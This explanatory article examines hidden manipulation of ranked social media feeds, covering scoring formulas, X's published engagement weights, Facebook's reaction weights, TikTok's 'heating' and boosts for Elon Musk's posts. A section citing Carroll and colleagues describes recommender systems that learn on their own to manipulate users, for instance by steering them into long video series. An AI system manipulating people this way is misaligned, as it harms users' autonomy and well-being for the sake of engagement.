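# Hidden manipulation of rankings in engagement-optimised recommender systems

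## Ranked feeds and what counts as hidden manipulation

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or products, for each user. On a social media site or video app, the resulting list is the user's feed. Platforms hold far more material than anyone could look at, and in *Recommended Selves* the philosopher Brown (2026) treats recommender systems primarily as a response to that overload. These systems determine what billions of people see, and in what order, on Facebook, X, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. The companies can change the order at any time, for everyone or for one person, and users have no easy way to notice. Hidden manipulation of a ranking means using that power to keep people on a service longer, in ways they don't know about and would object to if they did.

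The first social media feeds put the newest post on top. Such a feed is easy to build and understand, according to Brookings' *How Do Recommender Systems Work on Digital Platforms?*, but it works less well as a platform grows. The number of posts multiplies while the reader's free time stays the same, so the newest post is less and less likely to be the most interesting one. Time order is now used mainly as the usual baseline against which researchers compare a ranked feed to measure the effect of the ranking. It favours whoever posts most often, so it is not a neutral baseline.

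### How a feed is made

Most companies keep their ranking code secret, but in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) reconstructed a common design from company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. First, automated moderation filters remove material that breaks the law or the platform's rules, and flag some of the rest to be ranked lower later. The system then narrows perhaps millions of items to around 500 candidates that might plausibly interest the user. On platforms where people follow accounts, the candidates are mostly new posts from those accounts. On other platforms, a small model that needs little compute selects the candidates, often by roughly approximating the larger model that does the ranking.

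The system then ranks the candidates. Machine-learning models trained on past behaviour estimate how likely the user is to like, comment on, share or linger over each one. A formula, usually a weighted sum, combines these estimates into a ranking score for each item, and the system sorts the items by score. A re-ranking step then works on the list as a whole and might, for instance, break up a run of posts by the same author. Advertisements come from a separate recommender system and appear between the other items.

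X offers a practical example because the company has published much of its code. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces a single post through the 2025 release. The post is a reply from a paying account, and the viewer does not follow that account. It starts as one of about 1,700 candidates. Filters drop it if it is more than 48 hours old or if the viewer has already seen it. A model predicts 15 possible reactions, and the weighted sum of those predictions gives a base score. The system multiplies that score by 0.75 because the viewer does not follow the account, and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, which leaves about 56 percent of the base score. These are the default settings in the code, and X can run the live feed on others. More filters may then remove the post if Grok, the company's language model, has labelled it as spam or as violent. The remaining posts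 go into the feed alongside about twenty other modules, including advertisements and suggestions of accounts to follow.

The code that X (2026) released in May 2026 relies more on prediction. Its notes describe a single large model that uses a user's history of likes, replies and shares to predict 15 actions, four of them unfavourable (marking a post "not interested", blocking, muting and reporting). The company writes that it has eliminated every hand-made feature and most rules of thumb. The code still makes a few adjustments after the model runs, including one that lowers repeated posts by the same author and one for posts from accounts the user does not follow.

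A company can alter what people see at each of these steps. It can lower a post's score, which pushes the post down the feed, or drop the post from the candidates, which has much the same effect. A user looking at the finished feed cannot tell which happened.

### Engagement, retention and revenue

Engagement is measured user activity, such as clicks, likes, replies, watch time and return visits. Retention is the share of users who come back within a set period, and its opposite, churn, is when a user stops for a set period. Companies need engagement records to train their prediction models, and they also use them to run the business. In *Feed Ranking and Social Harms*, a presentation for a group of technology workers with experience inside social media companies, Shiffman describes ranking teams that base their work on the company's headline figures and on experiments on the feed. Shiffman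 warns that where a company rewards staff for changes that raise engagement, anyone who makes a change that lowers it also has to stop colleagues from accidentally undoing that change.

Engagement is closely tied to revenue. Messing explains in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* that engaging posts keep people logged in, so they see more advertisements and their activity yields more data. Suppose an app shows one advertisement after every ten videos. A user who watches 100 videos a day sees ten advertisements. If a new ranking raises that to 110 videos, the user sees eleven, and the company has a tenth more advertising space to sell without gaining any new users. Better retention increases the number of users instead. If 400 of every 1,000 newcomers still open the app after a month, rather than 300, the audience from that intake is a third larger. For a subscription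 service, returning users are the ones likely to keep paying.

The two measures can conflict. A feed with little variety may hold people's attention tonight but bore them by next month, and *Recommender Systems 101* (Knight-Georgetown Institute, 2025) gives this as one reason for the re-ranking step. Some companies address the conflict by having an algorithm choose the weights in the scoring formula to increase retention, even though retention is not part of the formula. Thorburn and colleagues also stress that no real platform ranks for engagement alone. Scores typically include penalties for things like low-quality news.

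A change that makes people use a platform for longer isn't necessarily a trick. Around 2011 and 2012, YouTube stopped ranking videos mainly by clicks and began to favour watch time and session length. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, report two explanations, which may both be true. The first is that clicks had rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, so watch time was a better sign that people had found a video worth watching. The second is that watch time converts directly into advertising. The change served both viewers and revenue, and nobody can tell from the ranking alone which the company cared about more.

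### Three ways the order can change unseen

Outsiders manipulate rankings too. Posters flood a time-ordered feed to stay at the top, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* raises the worry that people will use a published formula to game the system. Such manipulation by outsiders is a separate subject, closer to spam and fraud. When a platform changes its own ranking, it also holds most of the evidence of the change.

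Public argument about the platform's own conduct tends to conflate three different things. One is the undisclosed override, where someone at the company adds a boost, a penalty or an exception on top of the scoring formula without telling users. In the code that X released in 2023, Bekavac and Mayer found overrides that multiplied the scores of paying accounts by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. Anyone able to read the published code could find this boost, but it would have been an undisclosed override if X had kept the code private.

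An undisclosed choice of what the formula rewards differs from moving particular posts because it affects the whole feed. The company makes this choice by setting the engagement weights, which determine how much each predicted action adds to a post's score. Platforms change these weights often, and outsiders seldom learn the current values. X's 2025 code release names 30 ranking weights but lists them all as zero, because the real values load from settings that the company left out. Readers of the code can therefore see which reactions X predicts but not which ones it rewards.

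A learning system can also come to influence people in ways that no one chose. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a recommender trained to maximise engagement. Steering people into a long video series might increase engagement because people dislike abandoning something they have already put hours into, and so keep watching without much enjoying it. The paper distinguishes the incentive for this behaviour from the system actually learning it, since the system may have too little data or training to do so.

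Overrides, weights and acquired influence leave different traces. An override is a line of code that somebody decided to write. A weight is a number in a settings file, perhaps chosen after an experiment. Influence the model has acquired may appear in neither the code nor the settings, and show up only as changes in users' habits over months. An investigator who searches the code for a secret boost and finds none has learned little about the weights and almost nothing about acquired influence.

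### Four questions to ask of any case

Four questions help identify hidden manipulation in a ranked feed: did the order change, was longer use the aim, did the company conceal it, and would users object if they knew? These overlap with the four concepts that Carroll and colleagues use to sort definitions of manipulation (incentive, intent, covertness and harm), though the questions apply to a company's decisions as well as a machine's behaviour.

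Whether the order changed depends on the comparison. Every ranked feed differs from time order, so a difference from that baseline is uninformative. For an override, the useful comparison is with the same formula without it. For a new set of weights, it is with the same candidates ranked under the old set. Sometimes the order stays the same. For example, a boost that lifts a post's score from 40 to 44 doesn't move it if the next post up has 50. Acquired influence is harder to assess because the person may have changed as well as the list. Carroll and colleagues say that comparing users with their earlier selves is inadequate, since people change anyway and often for the better, as when a news reader learns something. The better comparison is with how the same people would have changed without the recommender, which nobody observes directly.

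YouTube's switch to watch time shows that a company can have mixed motives for changing its rankings. The best evidence of its aims is usually internal information about what it tested and which metric decided the outcome. Carroll and colleagues define covertness as the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. They use it to separate manipulation from persuasion, where the other party generally knows what is going on. By that measure, many recommenders may already count as covert, since few people understand how they work. A narrower and more useful test is to call an adjustment covert if it affects users and the company neither discloses it nor makes it visible in the feed. A help page stating that the feed uses "many signals" does not disclose a particular boost.

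Clicks don't show what users would object to. Shiffman quotes a 2018 note in which Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote that people engage more on average with posts that come close to breaking the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content." Finding out what users object to requires asking them, and they will not all give the same answer.

Three invented cases show how the answers can differ. In the first, a photo app's software predicts that a user, Dana, is about to quit. For a week, the app triples the scores of posts by Dana's closest friends without saying so. This override changed the order of posts, was meant to prolong use and was secret. But if told about it, Dana might be glad to have seen the photos and only mildly annoyed at the timing.

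In the second case, a shopping-video app earns a commission on sales. It quietly raises the weight on predicted purchases while telling users that the feed shows "what you love". People buy sooner and leave sooner. The company changed the order of the feed and hid the reason, and many users would object, but it never aimed to make them stay longer.

The third case is a video app that trains its model on total viewing over a month. The model learns to offer new users the first episode of a serial late in the evening, because people who start one then tend to return the next night. Users end up going to bed later, which they would object to strongly, and the ranking differs from any sensible baseline. It is less clear whether longer use was "the aim", because it was the training target but no one intended users to lose sleep. The company also cannot be hiding a pattern it has not noticed. If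 an analyst then finds the pattern and a manager decides to leave it running and keep quiet, the company is concealing something from that day on, and the influence continues by choice.

"Hidden manipulation" clearly applies only when all four answers are yes. Dana's app would qualify if it held back the friends' posts and moved one up the feed each evening so that Dana would keep returning to check. Philosophers disagree about which of these conditions manipulation requires, so cases where one answer is no are open to argument.

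Ordinary personalisation falls well short of hidden manipulation. It changes the order of a feed and may well lengthen use, but people generally know that the feed is a selection, and many are glad of it. Someone who watches cooking videos and gets more of them has little to complain about. Brown compares recommender systems with the friends, guidebooks and ratings that people have long relied on, often with relief. European regulators start from a similar view. A passage on children in the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* distinguishes deliberately addictive and exploitative design from the legitimate pursuit of engagement that respects people's autonomy and children's safety and does no significant harm. The law firm Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists personalised recommendations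 among the guidelines' examples of lawful persuasion, provided that they are based on transparent algorithms and users' preferences.

That proviso matters because few feeds are fully transparent. X has published more than most platforms but still withholds its weights. A user who knowingly accepts a personalised feed has not thereby agreed to every unannounced boost in it.

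## How weights on predicted actions decide the order of a feed

The weighted sum behind most ranked feeds fits on one line. The system multiplies the predicted probability of each action by its engagement weight and adds up the results:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

A post's ranking score is S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ, where p₁ is the predicted probability of the first action, w₁ is the weight on that action, and n is the number of actions the model predicts. Actions that suggest dislike, such as muting or reporting, have negative weights and lower the score. The system uses S only to sort posts, so doubling every weight does not change their order, and only the ratios between the weights matter.

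Each predicted probability is a forecast that can be checked against what users do. If a model gives each of 1,000 posts a 2 percent chance of a reply, about 20 of them should get one. The weights can't be checked this way; *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes them as the platform's own judgement of how much each reaction is worth.

A company can change these weights in a moment. The Knight First Amendment Institute explains that Twitter, now X, adjusted its weights so often that it kept them separate from the code it released in 2023. According to *Engagement Weight Calculator*, a website that reconstructs Twitter's formula, engineers could change them without deploying new software. They don't have to retrain a model either, and users see nothing on the screen to indicate that the order has changed.

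### A worked example

Suppose a feed has two posts to rank. Post A is a neighbour's question about a school closure, and post B is a photo of a dog. The table gives the model's predictions for one user and the scores calculated from them using three of X's 2023 weights (13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like).

| | Reply | Repost | Like | Score with reply weight 13.5 | Score with reply weight 5.0 |
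|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Post B | 0.005 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.3075 | 0.265 |

At the 2023 weights, A scores 13.5 × 0.02 + 1.0 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.33. B is four times as likely to get a like or a repost, but it scores only 0.3075, so A ranks above B. If the reply weight is cut to 5.0, as X did in the weights it published in August 2026, A loses more than half its score and B loses much less, so B ranks first. The example holds the other weights fixed and leaves out the other actions that X predicts.

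The posts, the user and the predictions are the same in both cases. A smaller cut would also have been enough, because the two posts tie at a reply weight of 12 and any lower weight puts B on top.

### X's published weights

In X's 2023 weights, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. A reply that the post's author then engaged with counted 150 times as much, according to an analysis by Messing that Bekavac and Mayer cite. Twitter had already revised its published weights by then. Readers of the first release had found that a like counted more than a retweet. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* reports that the company's engineers called those values a legacy of Jack Dorsey's time in charge and replaced them. In the 2023 weights that researchers now use, a retweet counts twice as much as a like.

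X's January 2026 code release, like the 2025 code, left out the values of the weights, according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026). X added its working weights to the public repository on 13 August 2026, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026). *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists the main positive weights: 20 for copying a post's link; about 5 each for replying, quoting and sharing by private message; 4 for following the author; 1 for reposting; and 0.5 for liking.

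X has kept adjusting these weights since. By about the end of November, it had raised the like weight to roughly 0.7 and the penalty for a predicted "not interested" from about 43 in August to about 56.

JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted blog walkthrough of the August code, explains that each weight multiplies the predicted probability that one particular viewer will act. The formula never counts the likes a post already has, so the weights don't make one copied link worth 40 likes. Rare actions also need large weights to affect the score noticeably. If a typical post has a 5 percent chance of a like and a 0.05 percent chance of a copied link, the like adds 0.025 to its score and the copied link adds only 0.01.

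The penalty on reports, which was 234 in August, is also multiplied by a predicted probability. If a viewer has a one in a thousand chance of reporting a post, the penalty lowers that post's score in that viewer's feed by 0.234 points, slightly more than a 40 percent chance of a like would add. Many people misread the penalty as meaning that one report cancels 468 likes.

A weight can also depend on who is posting. JOPR found that X adds 15 to the reply weight, bringing it to 20, for original posts when the poster and the viewer follow each other. The more likely the viewer is to reply, the more this raises the post's score.

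The published values do not show when X changed them. The cut in the reply weight from 13.5 to 5.0 became public in August 2026, but X could have made it at any time in the previous three years.

### When quick reactions stand in for thoughtful ones

A company that publishes its weights has also made the less obvious choice to add the weighted terms together. In a sum, any action can make up for any other. At the 2023 weights, an extra 27 percentage points of like probability add as much to the score as one extra point of reply probability, even for a post that almost nobody is expected to answer. Li and Gao call this engagement fungibility. They class likes and reposts as quick reactions because each takes one click, and replies and quotes as thoughtful ones because they require reading the post and writing something. An additive score lets a post reach the top of the feed on quick reactions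 alone.

The researchers are concerned that this helps unreliable news sources. They labelled about 2 percent of 40 million posts about the 2024 US election as low- or high-credibility, based on the websites the posts linked to. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33 percent of the replies, reposts and quotes on an average low-credibility post, and 46 percent on an average high-credibility one.

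Outsiders cannot run X's feed under different rules, so Li and Gao built a simulation. They trained a ranking model of the type X released in 2023 to predict replies, reposts, likes and quotes. They drew 5,000 posts, half of them from low-credibility sources, and converted each post's score into a number of views. They used another model to convert views into reactions, tuned so that reply counts matched the real data. They ran each scoring rule 100 times, changing only the rule. As a check, they compared simulated views with X's own view counts for about 19,000 labelled posts. Low-credibility posts got 22 percent of the simulated views and 21 percent of the real ones.

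On average, low-credibility posts received about a third as many real views as high-credibility posts. When Li and Gao write of narrowing the "credibility gap", they mean giving low-credibility posts less exposure, relative to the others, than the additive score gives them. Their evidence is therefore about how much the formula helps low-credibility posts, and does not show that these posts get more views than reliable news.

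Changing the weights mostly failed to reduce the help that ranking gave low-credibility posts. Li and Gao tried 2,083 different sets of weights, and 74 percent of them moved exposure towards those posts. Setting the weights on likes and reposts to zero, so that only replies and quotes counted, had 7 percent of the effect of the rule they eventually proposed. The most effective set had 75 percent of the rule's effect, but it put all the weight on quotes, and few companies would accept a feed ranked that way.

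In the simulation, X's August 2026 weights left most posts close to where they were. The new order had a correlation of 0.995 with the old one, where 1 would mean an identical order, probably because posts expected to draw many replies are usually expected to draw many likes too. A reversal like that of posts A and B can still happen whenever the company changes a weight.

Li and Gao propose to keep the weights and change the formula. Their rule first adds up the weighted predictions for replies and quotes alone, a subtotal that can be called T. It then multiplies the whole score by a number between 0 and 1:

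new score = S × σ((T − θ) / c)

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, θ is a threshold the company picks, and c sets how sharply the rule takes effect. A post at the threshold keeps half its score, while one far above it keeps nearly all of its score and one far below keeps almost none.

This example rescores posts A and B at the lower reply weight of 5.0, with θ set to 0.05 and c to 0.02. Post A has a T of 0.10, so it keeps 92 percent of its score and ends at 0.148. Post B has a T of 0.025, so it keeps 22 percent and ends at 0.059. Post A, the neighbour's question, ranks first again without any change to the weights.

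In the simulation, this rule cut the low-credibility posts' share of exposure by 5 percent with θ at 1 and by 8 percent with θ at 2, without reducing engagement. Most of the movement was in the middle of the ranking. The top tenth contained the same posts as before, so people who read only the first few screens might see little difference.

These results have several limitations. The simulated ranker uses 18 features of the account, the post and the time of day, while X's 2023 model used several thousand, including the viewer's history. Li and Gao never retrain their model, so they measure the immediate effect of a new rule but not what happens once posters and readers adapt to it. They also assume that X used the 2023 weights throughout the 2024 campaign, which only X could confirm. They recommend a field test with a cooperating platform to measure the real size of the effect.

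The threshold doesn't detect falsehoods either. Li and Gao had a language model rate the claims in 400 posts, and their rule moved the misleading posts down slightly less than the rest. One reason to doubt the underlying division is that it counts every reply as thoughtful, even a furious one. Facebook had made a similar assumption about comments years earlier. 404 Media (2026) reports on a study that found X's feed learns what people hate and shows them more of it.

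### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Most of what outsiders know about Facebook's weights comes from documents that leaked in 2021. The Washington Post analysed the documents and interviewed employees, following an earlier report by the Wall Street Journal, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed* by the education company DeepLearning.AI.

In 2016, Facebook added five emoji reactions to its like button: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. The Post found that from 2017 the ranking formula gave each reaction five times the weight of a like. Posts that drew emoji reactions tended to keep people engaged, and the company wanted more of those posts.

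In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would favour "meaningful social interactions", meaning exchanges between people rather than passive viewing. The Journal published the points system Facebook used to score these interactions. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a "significant" comment or reshare earned 30. Facebook also applied multipliers based on how the people involved were connected.

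Mark Zuckerberg presented the change as good for users' well-being. The internal documents show a second motive. Comments and other activity had declined during 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. As with YouTube's move to watch time, both motives could have been sincere.

Some of the company's own researchers soon wrote that the new approach had "unhealthy side effects" on political and news content, and that misinformation and violent material were unusually common among reshared posts. European political parties told Facebook that they had moved towards more negative messages because the ranking rewarded them. In 2019 data scientists at the company confirmed that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic material or low-quality news. These internal findings, from people with access to the data,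 are evidence of what the formula rewarded, but they don't establish how much the weights changed what users believed or did.

Facebook then lowered the weights in stages. It reduced the weight of the angry reaction from five likes to four in 2018 and cut all the emoji reactions to one and a half in 2020. In September 2020 it set the angry reaction to zero and raised love and sad to two. According to the Post, data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, while their activity on Facebook stayed the same, which suggests that by then the weight on anger was not increasing engagement.

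The company was less willing to make changes that might reduce engagement. In spring 2020 it stopped boosting civic and health posts based on how likely long chains of people were to reshare them. An employee proposed extending this change to other subjects. She recorded in an internal note, which the Journal published, that Zuckerberg would not do so if it meant a material loss of "meaningful social interactions".

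These weights were partly hidden. Facebook publicly announced the general aim, but users could not have learned from the announcement that an angry face counted as much as five likes.

### Watch time and return visits

A feed can also rank items by the time people are predicted to spend on them, which they can do without pressing anything, unlike replying or adding an emoji. To include time in the additive score, the model predicts a number of seconds instead of a probability, and the weight sets how much each second adds to the score.

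JOPR found that X's August 2026 weights added 0.004 to a post's score for each predicted second of viewing. Thirty predicted seconds added 0.12, the same as a 24 percent predicted chance of a like. Twitter's 2023 formula appeared to leave out viewing time. The Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed that at the time, because ranking by viewing time promotes trashy material that people can't help staring at but would never choose to share.

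Time matters even more on video apps. TikTok relies heavily on how long people watch each video, according to Ars Technica's *TikTok users don't have as much agency over their FYPs* (2026), and some users complain that unwanted videos keep coming even after they press "not interested". In 2021, the New York Times described an internal TikTok document that contained a simplified version of its ranking formula, which added up terms for likes, comments, whether the user would play the video and expected playing time.

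How a feed measures watch time is another choice that users can't see. Suppose people watch a ten-minute video for two minutes on average, and a 20-second clip to the end. Ranking by seconds watched favours the long video, at 120 seconds to 20, while ranking by the share watched favours the clip, at 100 percent to 20. A company could switch between these measures and describe both to its users as "watch time".

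Return visits are harder to build into a score. In principle, a model could predict the probability that a user will open the app tomorrow after seeing a given post today, and the formula could give that prediction a weight. But one post among a hundred rarely decides whether someone comes back, so the model would have to detect a very small effect in very noisy data.

Choosing the other weights to raise retention avoids that problem. AlgoMaster, a site that teaches software design, recommends choosing them by experiment. The company gives two large groups of users different weights and compares how many stay active. Suppose each group has a million people, and after a month 40.0 percent of the first group and 40.4 percent of the second are still active. The second group has 4,000 more active users, so the company uses its weights for everyone.

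Nobody needs to know why the second group stayed. With its weights, people may have seen better posts, or more arguments that they felt they had to return to.

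## Boosts, penalties and exceptions applied outside the scoring formula

An override is a more precise way to favour one account or demote one kind of video than changing an engagement weight. It can move only those posts, regardless of the reactions the model predicts for them.

The simplest override multiplies a post's finished score, as X does when it lowers posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow. X uses another multiplier to stop one author from filling a feed. tang-vu, in *X Algorithm Playbook*, gives the rule from the company's 2026 code:

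multiplier = (1 − f) × dᵏ + f

Here k is the number of posts by the same author that already rank higher, d sets how fast the multiplier shrinks, and f is the floor it shrinks towards. If d is 0.8 and f is 0.2, an author's top post keeps its full score, the second keeps 84 percent and the third keeps 71 percent.

Other overrides bypass the score. A company can reserve slots, as X does for the advertisements and account suggestions that it inserts at fixed positions. It can also filter posts out. Bekavac and Mayer found references to filters against posts from "competitor" accounts and web addresses in leftover 2023 code that X's 2025 feed no longer runs. A company can also keep a list of favoured accounts or posts. X has an internal table of "evergreen" posts, and its 2025 code includes extra routes for evergreen material to become a candidate for the feed. Those routes are off by default,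 and the published code doesn't show how a post gets into the table.

### How a multiplier reorders a feed

X's 2023 code multiplied the ranking scores of posts from paying accounts by two or four. If four posts, A to D, have scores of 0.50, 0.42, 0.30 and 0.20, doubling D's score to 0.40 moves it past C. Multiplying it by four gives 0.80 and puts D first, ahead of three posts with higher predicted engagement.

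Any factor above 2.5 puts D first, so in this feed a factor of 1,000 has the same effect on D's rank as a factor of 3. Very large factors matter for posts with very low scores, such as a post scoring 0.001, which needs a factor above 500 to beat A.

If the predictions are right, the company also loses some engagement by putting D first, because the user would have been more likely to react to A. A company that only wanted more activity today would have little reason to do this, so an override usually serves some other aim, such as pleasing a partner or limiting harm, as with Facebook's emergency ranking measures of 2020. The main exception is an override meant to account for something the formula leaves out, such as whether the user comes back next week.

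### TikTok's "heating" of chosen videos

Forbes' *TikTok’s Secret ‘Heating’ Button Can Make Anyone Go Viral* (January 2023) revealed that TikTok staff could push chosen videos into For You, the app's main feed. The report drew on six current and former employees and on internal documents. One document, which Deseret News quotes, defines heating as boosting videos "through operation and intervention to achieve a certain number of video views."

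According to The Daily Beast's *TikTok Reportedly Has a Secret Feature to Make Anyone Go Viral*, TikTok staff can "heat" a video by entering the number of views they want, and the system makes sure the video gets them. A post whose score has been multiplied can still lose to a higher-scoring post, but a heated video still gets those views even if the model predicts that viewers will skip it.

Former employees told Forbes that staff often used heating to court influencers and brands, offering them reach in exchange for partnerships. TikTok confirmed the practice but described its purpose differently. Search Engine Journal's *TikTok Staff Can Decide What Goes Viral* reports that the company's stated aim is to "introduce celebrities and emerging creators." Spokesperson Jamie Favazza also told Forbes that heating was meant to give users more varied content. These accounts are compatible, since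 a celebrity can be both new to the app and a useful partner. All of them concern who gets seen, and none describes longer viewing as the goal.

According to the internal documents, heated videos made up about 1 to 2 percent of daily views, while TikTok said that 0.002 percent of videos were heated. Both figures can be correct, because the first is a share of views and the second is a share of videos. If they covered the same market and period, a heated video would have received 500 to 1,000 times as many views as the average video. The share of views is the better measure of what users saw, and TikTok's figure on its own makes the practice seem negligible.

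Users could not recognise a heated video. Fernandez (2023), in *The Secret “Heating” Button*, notes that heated videos looked like any other recommendation and carried no advertising label, although TikTok had presented the feed as the work of an algorithm. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, told Forbes that disclosing where and how TikTok uses heating "would be a first step". The public evidence dates from 2023, so outsiders don't know how much heating TikTok does now.

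### Boosts for X's owner and paying users

In February 2023, the year after Elon Musk bought Twitter, his post about the Super Bowl drew about 9.1 million impressions, while one by President Biden drew nearly 29 million. Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, which relies on internal documents and interviews with people familiar with the events, reports that Musk flew back to the Bay Area that night, that his deputies told engineers they would lose their jobs if they didn't fix the problem, and that about 80 people worked on it.

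By Monday afternoon the engineers had exempted Musk's posts from the filters that select good content, multiplied his posts' scores by 1,000, and lifted the rule that stops one account from flooding the feed. Staff called the boost a "power user multiplier", though it applied only to Musk. People who opened the app that day found a dozen or more of his posts and replies.

The official purpose was to fix a fault in "engagement across the platform". There may have been a real fault, since some internal estimates suggested that Musk's posts appeared only about half as often as their past performance warranted. Engineers also pointed out that many people had blocked or muted him, which would lower his reach even without a fault. Neither explanation would justify multiplying one person's scores by 1,000.

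Musk first joked about the flood of posts and promised "adjustments". After Platformer published its report, he called it "bogus" and blamed a "disgruntled employee", according to Fortune. Some outside evidence supports the report. Nickels (2023), in *Twitter data appears to support claims new algorithm inflated reach*, describes data that a researcher at Queensland University of Technology collected through Twitter's API. The data appear to show that Musk's reach was inflated, but reach figures can't identify the code responsible.

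Platformer's sources said engineers soon lowered the factor below 1,000 but kept the boost. The reduction may have made little difference, since a much smaller factor can put a popular account first.

It is unclear whether Musk's posts still get special treatment, although researchers have studied a jump in his reach in 2024. The published code offers limited help. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, says that earlier versions directly revealed preferences for Musk's posts. However, according to an analysis by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, some of the controversial code in the 2023 release only counted how often posts from specific groups of users appeared, and Twitter deleted it soon after the release. Counting posts doesn't boost them, though the company may have used the totals to decide what to change. Wiedemann worries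 that, with the January 2026 code, any preference could be inside the trained model, where no one reading the code would find it.

X's 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying accounts. Bekavac and Mayer found that it also let their posts reach strangers even if nobody in the viewer's network had liked the post or followed the author, which was normally required. Creators eligible to sell subscriptions got smaller boosts of 1.1 and 1.3. None of these rules runs in the 2025 code. Instead, the ranking model receives the author's paid status as an input and may have learned to raise or lower posts because of it. The effect of that input can only be found by testing the model, whereas the earlier boost of four could be read in the code.

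These boosts served to extend Musk's own reach and sell subscriptions. They may have kept some users on the platform longer and surely drove others away, but longer use was not the documented aim.

### The Kentucky allegation

The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2024), filed after 14 attorneys general had investigated TikTok for more than two years, alleges that the company changed its algorithm to show fewer unattractive people in the For You feed. It cites an internal "US Weekly Report" that had noted a "high volume of … not attractive subjects" in the feed before the alleged change.

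Headlines such as Michigan Public's (2024) turned this into a flat statement that TikTok's algorithm prioritises beautiful people. Louisville Public Media (2024) was more careful, writing that the wording "seems to suggest" a deliberate adjustment to exclude people the company considered unattractive. That caution is justified because the quotation from the weekly report has a gap in the middle, and Kentucky quotes nothing about the change itself. TikTok might have added a penalty for certain videos, which would clearly be an override, or it might have retrained a model or changed how it measured video quality, which might not be.

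A second quotation also appears out of context. ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* links the alleged change to TikTok's internal knowledge that content on the app could "perpetuate a narrow beauty norm". In the complaint, that phrase comes from an internal document on digital wellbeing and refers to TikTok's visual effects. It shows that some staff knew such a norm could be harmful, but not that anyone was discussing the ranking.

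The Kentucky Attorney General argues that the change put engagement before young users' safety. That motive is plausible, because videos of attractive people may well hold attention, but the passage gives no figures for viewing time before and after the change. TikTok's spokesman responded to the complaint as a whole, saying that it cherry-picked misleading quotes and took outdated documents out of context. Without the weekly report and the record of any change that followed, outsiders can't tell whether TikTok made the change as Kentucky describes it, or whether it still applies.

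### X's 2026 boosts and a coding error

On 13 July 2026 X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced a "small tweak" to make users' posts more visible to their mutuals (people they follow who also follow them). *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes the explanation: "We noticed this data was missing from the algo". Friends had been appearing less often in people's replies, and the reply section had come to feel like a "battleground" among strangers. *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (Moon, 2026) describes the change as a boost for users' replies under their friends' posts. MediaPost's *X* (2026) describes the fault as a coding glitch that may also have filled the main feed with accounts people didn't follow.

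Before that announcement, an outsider with good data could have argued persuasively that X was deliberately provoking arguments to keep people active. X's formula rewards predicted replies, and quarrels produce replies. Friends had become harder to find in the replies, strangers had taken their place, and conversations felt more hostile. Deliberate provocation would have produced much the same changes.

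If Bier's account is right, nobody was trying to make people use X for longer, and X could not have been concealing a fault it hadn't noticed. Both points would change answers in the test for hidden manipulation. The evidence for his account comes mostly from X itself, and confirming it would require internal records of when the data went missing and when staff first knew.

Mistakes of this kind can still favour engagement over time. When an error makes people leave, the company's daily figures drop and somebody investigates. Staff have less reason to investigate an error that makes people argue and stay, because the figures look good. A feed could drift towards hostility through a series of honest mistakes because the company corrects the unprofitable ones faster.

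The code that X published a month later adds 15 points to the reply weight when the poster and viewer follow each other, which fits Bier's announcement. This bonus is part of the scoring formula, so it is not strictly an override.

X's boost for new posts is closer to a reserved slot. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a December 2026 thread based on an AI-assisted reading of X's code, Mick reports that X tries out new posts from accounts with fewer than 50,000 followers on people who don't follow them. Early likes help decide which posts get a trial. A trial post appears at around position 16 in the feed, and the trial lasts for the post's first two hours or 200 views. A recent change limits trials to viewers who read the post's language.

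X probably gives new posts from small accounts a trial at position 16 because its model has little data on them. If they were ranked on predictions alone, these posts might never get enough views to show that the predictions were wrong. The trial gives up a little engagement now to gain information, and it also helps smaller creators. X discloses the trial in its code, but few of the people who see position 16 will have read that code.

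Mick also describes penalties that work against engagement. X labels posts that fish for replies, and according to its own description of the label, predicted replies no longer count towards such a post's rank. One switch is missing from the public code, so Mick could not confirm that the penalty is active. X has also built a 70 percent cut, called "negativity", for strangers' posts that draw unusually many reposts or link clicks, but has left it switched off. If X turned these penalties on, it would give up some predicted activity to improve the feed.

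### The claim that apps hold back likes

According to a popular story, Instagram hides some of the likes on a new photo so that the disappointed user will keep checking. Quartz traces the story to a January 2018 article in the Globe and Mail. The article relayed a secondhand claim from Matt Mayberry, who worked at another company, a California startup called Dopamine Labs. He said it was well known in the industry that Instagram did this to people who used the app too little.

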